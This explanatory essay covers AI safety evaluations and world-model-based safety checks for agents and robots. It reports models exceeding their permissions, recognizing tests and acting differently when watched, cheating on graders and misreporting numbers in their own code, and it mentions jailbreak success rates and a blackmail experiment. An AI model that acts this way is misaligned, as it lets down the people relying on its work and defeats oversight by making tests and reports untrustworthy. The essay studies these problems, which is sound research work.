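*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and compared their scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, a knowledge test, with the success rate of attacks meant to draw out harmful answers. Over the 100 combinations of model and language, the correlation was −0.47, so attacks tended to fail more often where models scored higher on the knowledge test. In English, for example, models averaged 89% on the test and attacks succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 88% and 48% in Spanish.

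The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers subtracted each model's average and each language's average. This means models were not safer in the languages they knew unusually well, and general differences between models and between languages explain nearly all of the original correlation. One such difference could be that developers do more safety training in English. The adjustment also removes any safety benefit that a more capable model has in every language, so the result doesn't prove that capability has no effect.

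Comparisons between two releases are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards OpenAI applies in its products, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI had also changed the alignment training, so the result doesn't show that greater capability caused the drop.

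Other capable new models have had mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model resisted hidden malicious instructions at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every relevant test. As an agent, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work, which suggests that Anthropic had changed how the model balances helping against refusing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

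An agent that passes every safety test can still cause serious harm. If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The failure rate also doesn't measure severity. An agent that deletes a $10 file in 5% of runs does an average of 50 cents of damage per run, while one that destroys a $1 million database in 0.1% of runs does $1,000. Companies are likely to give their most capable agents access to the most valuable systems, so severity could rise while the failure rate falls.

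### Guessing when a model doesn't know

Some recent figures separate what a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a test of factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, by a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to answer correctly:

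$$\text{Guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The table combines these figures with results from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The Intelligence Index is the firm's overall measure of capability. Some entries are calculated from a model's net score, which is its share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones.

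| Model | Capability index | Right answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First place | 79% | About 57% | 12% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second place | – | 59% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 58% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 65% | 50% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | About 50 | 48% | 4% | 2% |

Carbon and Opus 5.5 are almost equally capable by this index, but Opus 5.5's guessing rate is more than four times as high. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a guessing rate of 8%. Differences between developers again seem to matter more than capability.

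However, a company's more capable model sometimes has a higher guessing rate than its less capable one. Google's Carbon has more knowledge than Argon but also a higher guessing rate, and OpenAI's rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The amount of reasoning may also affect the rate, since Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

A model can avoid wrong answers by having more knowledge or by declining to answer when it lacks the knowledge. When it lacks the answer, Fable 5.2 guesses at least about as readily as Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it lacks the answer less often. Argon has the least knowledge of the four models with full figures, but it gives the fewest wrong answers because it often declines to answer. Which model is safest depends on the use. A doctor who can look things up may prefer Argon to Fable 5.2, particularly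 if a confident wrong answer could hurt a patient.

Training can easily encourage guessing. If a grader gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages −0.8 points. This change in the objective makes guessing score worse than admitting ignorance, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

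The capability ranking partly depends on these results. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the index on right answers on this test and 5% on a low guessing rate. Carbon's lower guessing rate therefore gives it about two points over Opus 5.5, more than its one-point lead. The test also measures wrong answers, which can cause harm, but not what anyone does with them.

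### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it. It is a kind of world modeling, since the model forms a more accurate picture of its own situation, but it makes good behavior in tests weaker evidence of safety.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or to be a bad model that misbehaves in 20% of tempting situations. The model then passes 20 tests in a row. If a bad model couldn't recognize tests, it would pass all 20 only about 1% of the time, so the developer could be almost 99% sure that this one is safe. But if a bad model recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those, it has only a 2% chance (0.1 × 0.2) of failing each test. It would then pass all 20 about 67% of the time, leaving a 40% chance that this model is bad.

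Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it has noticed that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, by contrast, Claude Opus 4 behaved much better when it said it was in a test.

Evidence that models can recognize tests goes back to at least 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could identify alignment tests and could often identify their exact purpose. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied a simple linear readout to the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, the readout would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by chance. The paper also notes that recognition seems to increase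 with model size. This kind of readout shows that the information is present in the model, but the model may not act on it.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models behave differently when they recognize a safety test. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews test records, and a judge model scores how strongly recognizing the test shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that recognition shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic published little about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much, and without that information nobody can correct the safety results for the effect of recognition.

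The most direct way to find out whether signs of a test change a model's behavior is to vary those signs and keep the task the same. When peralice did this, adding one line sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 looked so honest that peralice at first mistook some of the recorded cheating for grader errors, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also exploited the weak grading of an ordinary programming task about as much as Opus 5.5 did, so its better average may come mainly from avoiding the more obvious traps.

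GPT-6.2 Astra may show a similar gap between tests and use. It cheated less than any other model in Gray Swan's results. But in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls it "pretty misaligned" and complains that it often pursues what an AI grader would reward instead of what the user meant. This is one commentator's judgment. The model could also cheat less on Gray Swan's tasks than elsewhere without recognizing that it is being tested.

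## Using a world model to check actions before they are taken

Developers can check each action before an agent takes it, even if they can't be sure how the agent will behave. A world model predicts the action's outcome, and a separate rule rejects the action if that outcome is too harmful. Better prediction should improve safety more in this design than in most others. For example, a car near a parked truck could use a new sensor to save time by accepting a small risk of hitting someone, but a strict enough limit on risk would prevent this.

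### Limits and penalties

Take the robot arm that has to carry a full mug past a laptop, again with invented numbers.

| Plan | Value for the task | Predicted chance of wetting the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Over the laptop | 10 | 8% |
| Around the laptop | 7 | 0.5% |
| Stay put | 0 | 0% |

With a 1% risk limit, the software discards the first plan and picks the second. It could instead subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from each plan's score for each percentage point of risk. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, going over the laptop scores 8.4 and going around scores 6.9, so the arm goes over. The arm goes around only if $\lambda$ is above 0.4.

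If the world model wrongly estimates the first plan's risk at 0.5%, that plan falls within the limit and scores higher than the second plan under any penalty. A more accurate model would correct the error.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used both methods to train simulated robots and cars. Its world model predicts the next state, the reward, and a separate safety cost for events such as touching an obstacle. In one version, the planner simulates about 500 action sequences of 15 steps each. If enough of them stay under the cost limit, it ranks those by reward. Otherwise, it ranks all of them by lowest cost. It then samples new sequences around the best ones, repeats this several times, and carries out only the first action before planning again.

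Another version trains a policy $\pi$ inside the world model by solving

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J^R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J^C(\pi) - b\big)$$

where $J^R$ is the expected reward, $J^C$ the expected safety cost and $b$ the limit. The penalty $\lambda$ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, so the designers choose a limit instead of guessing the right penalty. The table gives results for this version.

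| Task | System | Safety cost per run | Task result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road driving | SafeDreamer | 2.2 | 100% arrived |
| Road driving | PPO, no world model | 14.1 | 72% arrived |
| Formula One track | SafeDreamer | 0.43 | Reward 25.3 |
| Formula One track | DreamerV3 | 56.36 | Reward 32.2 |
| Racing without skids | SafeDreamer | 0.04 | Reward 763 |
| Racing without skids | DreamerV3 | 580 | Reward 775 |

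SafeDreamer did much better than the method without a world model, but the two methods also handle safety differently. DreamerV3 has the world model that SafeDreamer builds on, but no safety cost. Adding the cost removed over 99% of the harm on both tracks, so most of that improvement must come from the change of objective.

The quality of the model mattered too. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the world model to reconstruct what the robot saw, the safety cost did not fall. Giving the model a larger internal representation made the safety cost fall further. But even a planner with an exact simulator struggled among moving obstacles, because it looked only a short way ahead and had no estimate of the costs beyond that.

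### Harms that a camera doesn't show

Some accidents become unavoidable before anything looks wrong. If a robot yanks an open bag of candy up by the bottom, the candy will spill whatever it does next. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, trained a filter to recognize such states. A classifier $\ell$ learns from labeled images to give a negative score to states where the harm has already happened. The filter then computes

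$$V(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that the world model predicts after action $a$. If $V$ is negative, every available action leads to a failure sooner or later. Just before that point, the filter overrides the robot's usual program and takes the safest action.

In simulated handling of cluttered objects, the filter cut failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered program trained by imitation. In a simpler test with a car and one obstacle, a filter that learned from images kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, while a filter given the exact state did so for 246. Having the exact state may have helped, but chance could explain a difference that small.

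Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, found a much larger effect when an ordinary camera couldn't show the danger. A robot held a pan of wax on a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter whose world model used only an ordinary camera failed in 17 of 20 trials. A filter whose world model also used an infrared camera never failed. Both used the same rule and filtering method, so this is strong evidence that a better world model can prevent harm.

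An ordinary accuracy score would have hidden most of the problem. A simple readout from the ordinary camera's images was 87% accurate at detecting whether the wax was too hot, mainly because the wax usually wasn't. Kim and colleagues estimate that those images removed only 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 85% for both cameras together. In a second task, a robot tipped an opaque bottle full of rice. The camera-only model predicted that a spill was unlikely for over half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor added, the model made that mistake once.

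When a model can't separate safe actions from dangerous ones, a filter can stay safe only by refusing both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this by sorting recorded actions into groups that look alike to the model. Suppose 100 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones fall into three groups:

| Group | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
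|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 9 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

A filter that makes one decision per group has to refuse B and C to stop every unsafe action, so it also refuses 40% of the safe ones. If a better model could tell the unsafe action in C from the rest, that figure would fall to 30%. In a navigation test, Mootz and colleagues set every filter to the same maximum chance of accepting an unsafe action. The filter with a separate network trained only on safety labels refused the fewest safe actions, and the robot reached the most goals with it. The better representation therefore made the robot more useful under the same limit on accident risk.

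How far ahead an agent should predict also depends on how accurate its world model is. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026), a longer lookahead made simulated agents less safe in some navigation tasks but not in tasks with a speed limit. The paper's explanation is that a longer lookahead helps when the model is accurate but makes its errors more harmful when it is not.

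### Checks on software agents

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate a computer. In one case, an agent tried to change a computer's main version of Python to get a project running. This would have solved the immediate problem but broken other software that needed the old version. SafePred uses a language model to predict the short-term and long-term effects of each action and check them against written safety policies. If the model finds a violation, the agent gets an explanation and has to propose a different action.

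On the OS-Harm benchmark, a GPT-4o agent followed the policies in 87% of tasks with no protection and 99% with SafePred. SafePred also raised the share of tasks it completed from 22% to 35%. But general safety instructions alone raised compliance to 95%, so prediction doesn't explain the whole gain. When Chen and colleagues tried six language models as the predictor, compliance ranged from 92% to 99%. The high-capacity models did best, while weaker ones often mistook reasonable steps for dangerous ones.

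In June 2026, Song and Cai, in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, combined two predictors. Their agents work through sets of linked jobs, such as repairs that have to happen in a certain order. A language model chooses an action and imagines which jobs will change status, and a small network trained on real outcomes makes the same prediction. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of predicted changes, their agreement is

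$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

For example, if the language model predicts that jobs 1 and 2 will change and the network predicts that only job 1 will, $C$ is 0.5. Low agreement makes the language model revise its plan, and moderate agreement raises the action's estimated risk. The agent also looks for safer alternatives to high-risk actions.

The rate of risky actions was 21.8% for a language model that replanned as it went and 6.8% for the hybrid. Without the step that reconsiders risky actions, the hybrid's rate was 11.8%. Most of these runs used a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini's behavior, so the figures are less certain for real agents. Song and Cai swapped the small network for others whose accuracy ranged from 69.8% to 99.5%, but task success stayed near 77%. Even the least accurate network predicted changes in the jobs with 98.5% accuracy, which may have been all the planner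 needed.

The most careful test of such checks, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found less encouraging results. It compared agents without predictions, agents with predictions they could consult, and agents with a check that could block actions. The first three columns of results show scores out of 100 for how well agents kept to safety limits in digital office work. The last two show the share of household tasks they completed with confirmed safety.

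| Agent and predictor | Office: none | Office: optional | Office: enforced | Household: none | Household: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Enforced checks made all four agents safer in office work, though the agents used over six times as much text per task. Optional predictions made two of the four less safe. In the household tasks, enforcement clearly helped only Gemini.

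Zhao and colleagues also varied the predictions given to Qwen in the office tasks. Replacing them with irrelevant text raised Qwen's safety score by 3.5 points, but it completed less work. Inverting them raised the safety score to 90.1 but cut task completion from 82.4 to 13.7, and an agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule. The researchers also tried each action in an isolated copy of the environment before the agent took it, which shows exactly what the action's immediate result would be. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary predictions, because agents still broke rules later in the task.

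Looking ahead may help partly by making an agent reason before it acts. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that imagined outcomes help largely by restating knowledge the agent already has. That fits the results of Tang and colleagues, whose checking step made agents safer without simulating anything.

### When a wrong prediction gives approval

A check can make an agent more dangerous if people or the agent rely on it too much. The survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns of a "predictive safety illusion", and another survey, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), notes that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable. Zhao and colleagues saw this happen when an agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without checking further. People can also manipulate such predictors.

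High accuracy does little to prevent false approval. For example, the simulator that never predicted a drop was still usually right. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that several models missed more of the risks when predicting further ahead, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady.

A world model's predictions can be especially bad for situations missing from its training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a world model had never been trained on a robot entering the danger zone. When used to simulate this, it predicted that the robot would jump from the danger zone to a safe place.

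Engineers often try to catch a world model's errors by training several predictors and treating disagreement among them as a warning. But predictors trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that long simulations in a widely used type of world model drift toward familiar situations. The predictions then agree more even as they become less accurate.

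Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the model's own surprise as the warning. At each step, their filter measures the distance between the state the model predicted, $\hat{z}_t$, and the state it infers from the new observation, $z_t$. Recent errors set a radius $q$ around the next prediction, and the filter judges the action by the worst state within that radius:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat{z}_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z)$$

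The radius can stay small while predictions are accurate, and the robot works normally. After several inaccurate predictions in a row, the radius grows and the filter intervenes earlier.

In one simulation, a car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. The car crashed when it used the competing predictors, whose outputs kept agreeing, but the surprise-based filter steered it away in time. Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. When its camera images arrived late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative.

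The filter left more tasks unfinished when the model was wrong. It can't prevent an irreversible first mistake, because it has to observe an error before it can react. Surprise also won't reveal a danger that the sensors can't detect, such as the temperature of the wax.

### LeCun's objective-driven AI

Three well-known proposals would make checks like these the basis of safe AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published the first in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In this design, which he later called objective-driven AI, an agent searches for the actions whose predicted outcome scores lowest on a cost function. Engineers fix part of the function permanently, and another part learns to estimate future costs.

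The safety argument assumes that the agent can act only by minimizing this cost, so it can't ignore a safety rule the way a language model can ignore an instruction. But LeCun's design also allows quick, habitual actions without planning, which would bypass the check. The argument also assumes that engineers can write a cost term for every harm that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem shows how bad the outcome can be if they omit one.

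The remaining premise is that the world model can predict these harms. LeCun wants the model to work with abstract representations that drop unpredictable detail, such as the movement of leaves. This makes prediction easier, but the model might also drop something that matters for safety.

Parts of the design now work. V-JEPA 2, a world model that Meta released in June 2025, can plan a robot arm's movements by choosing those whose predicted result is close to a picture of the goal. That objective has no separate safety term. LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop world models.

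### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system without goals that would develop theories about the world and use them to answer questions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that another agent's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the probability was too high.

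The first premise is that a system trained only to explain and predict won't try to influence events. This is plausible for a simple predictor, but goals might still emerge in a very capable one. People could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would achieve what they want. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

The second premise is that weighing many theories prevents overconfidence. Suppose a theory with 90% of the weight predicts no harm from an action, and another with 10% predicts a 50% chance of harm. The combined estimate is a 5% chance of harm, so a limit of 1% would block the action, while a system that used only the most heavily weighted theory would approve it. This works only if the system's theories include one that predicts the harm and the system gives that theory a reasonable weight. Exact calculations are also impractical for a complicated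 world, so the system would have to approximate them.

Someone has to define harm and set the limit on acceptable risk. A system that reasons in language can describe far more kinds of harm than a list of obstacles can, but it may interpret "harm" differently from the people who wrote the question it is answering. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI. SafePred resembles the Scientist AI guardrail, but its predictor is an ordinary language model that doesn't weigh rival theories.

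### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes the strictest check. Experts, possibly with help from AI, would write a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier would then have to prove that an AI system's actions keep the probability of an unacceptable outcome below some bound.

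The proof can be perfect and the system still unsafe, because it covers only the modeled world. If $\epsilon$ is the proven bound, then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \epsilon + P(\text{the model is wrong in a way that matters})$$

If a proof bounds the probability of failure at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model contains an important error, the risk can only be bounded at about 1%. Responsibility-sensitive safety has the same weakness on a small scale, since its proof about following distances fails when ice makes the brakes weaker than assumed. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include its own uncertainty, which helps with the possible errors its designers thought of.

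Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the physical world, or measure its current state, precisely enough for strong guarantees about most serious AI risks. The objection is persuasive for an agent that can act anywhere, but weaker for one that only controls a power grid, where engineers have good equations and can state the harm as a voltage or load outside safe limits. Specifying "don't manipulate anyone" is much harder, because the model would need to represent what people believe and why.

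An advantage of this approach is that outsiders can inspect the safety rule and the assumptions behind it, which they can't easily do with a penalty encoded in a neural network. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched a £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach, with Dalrymple as its first director. The program's early plans focused on areas such as energy networks, where experts can check the mathematical model against measurements.
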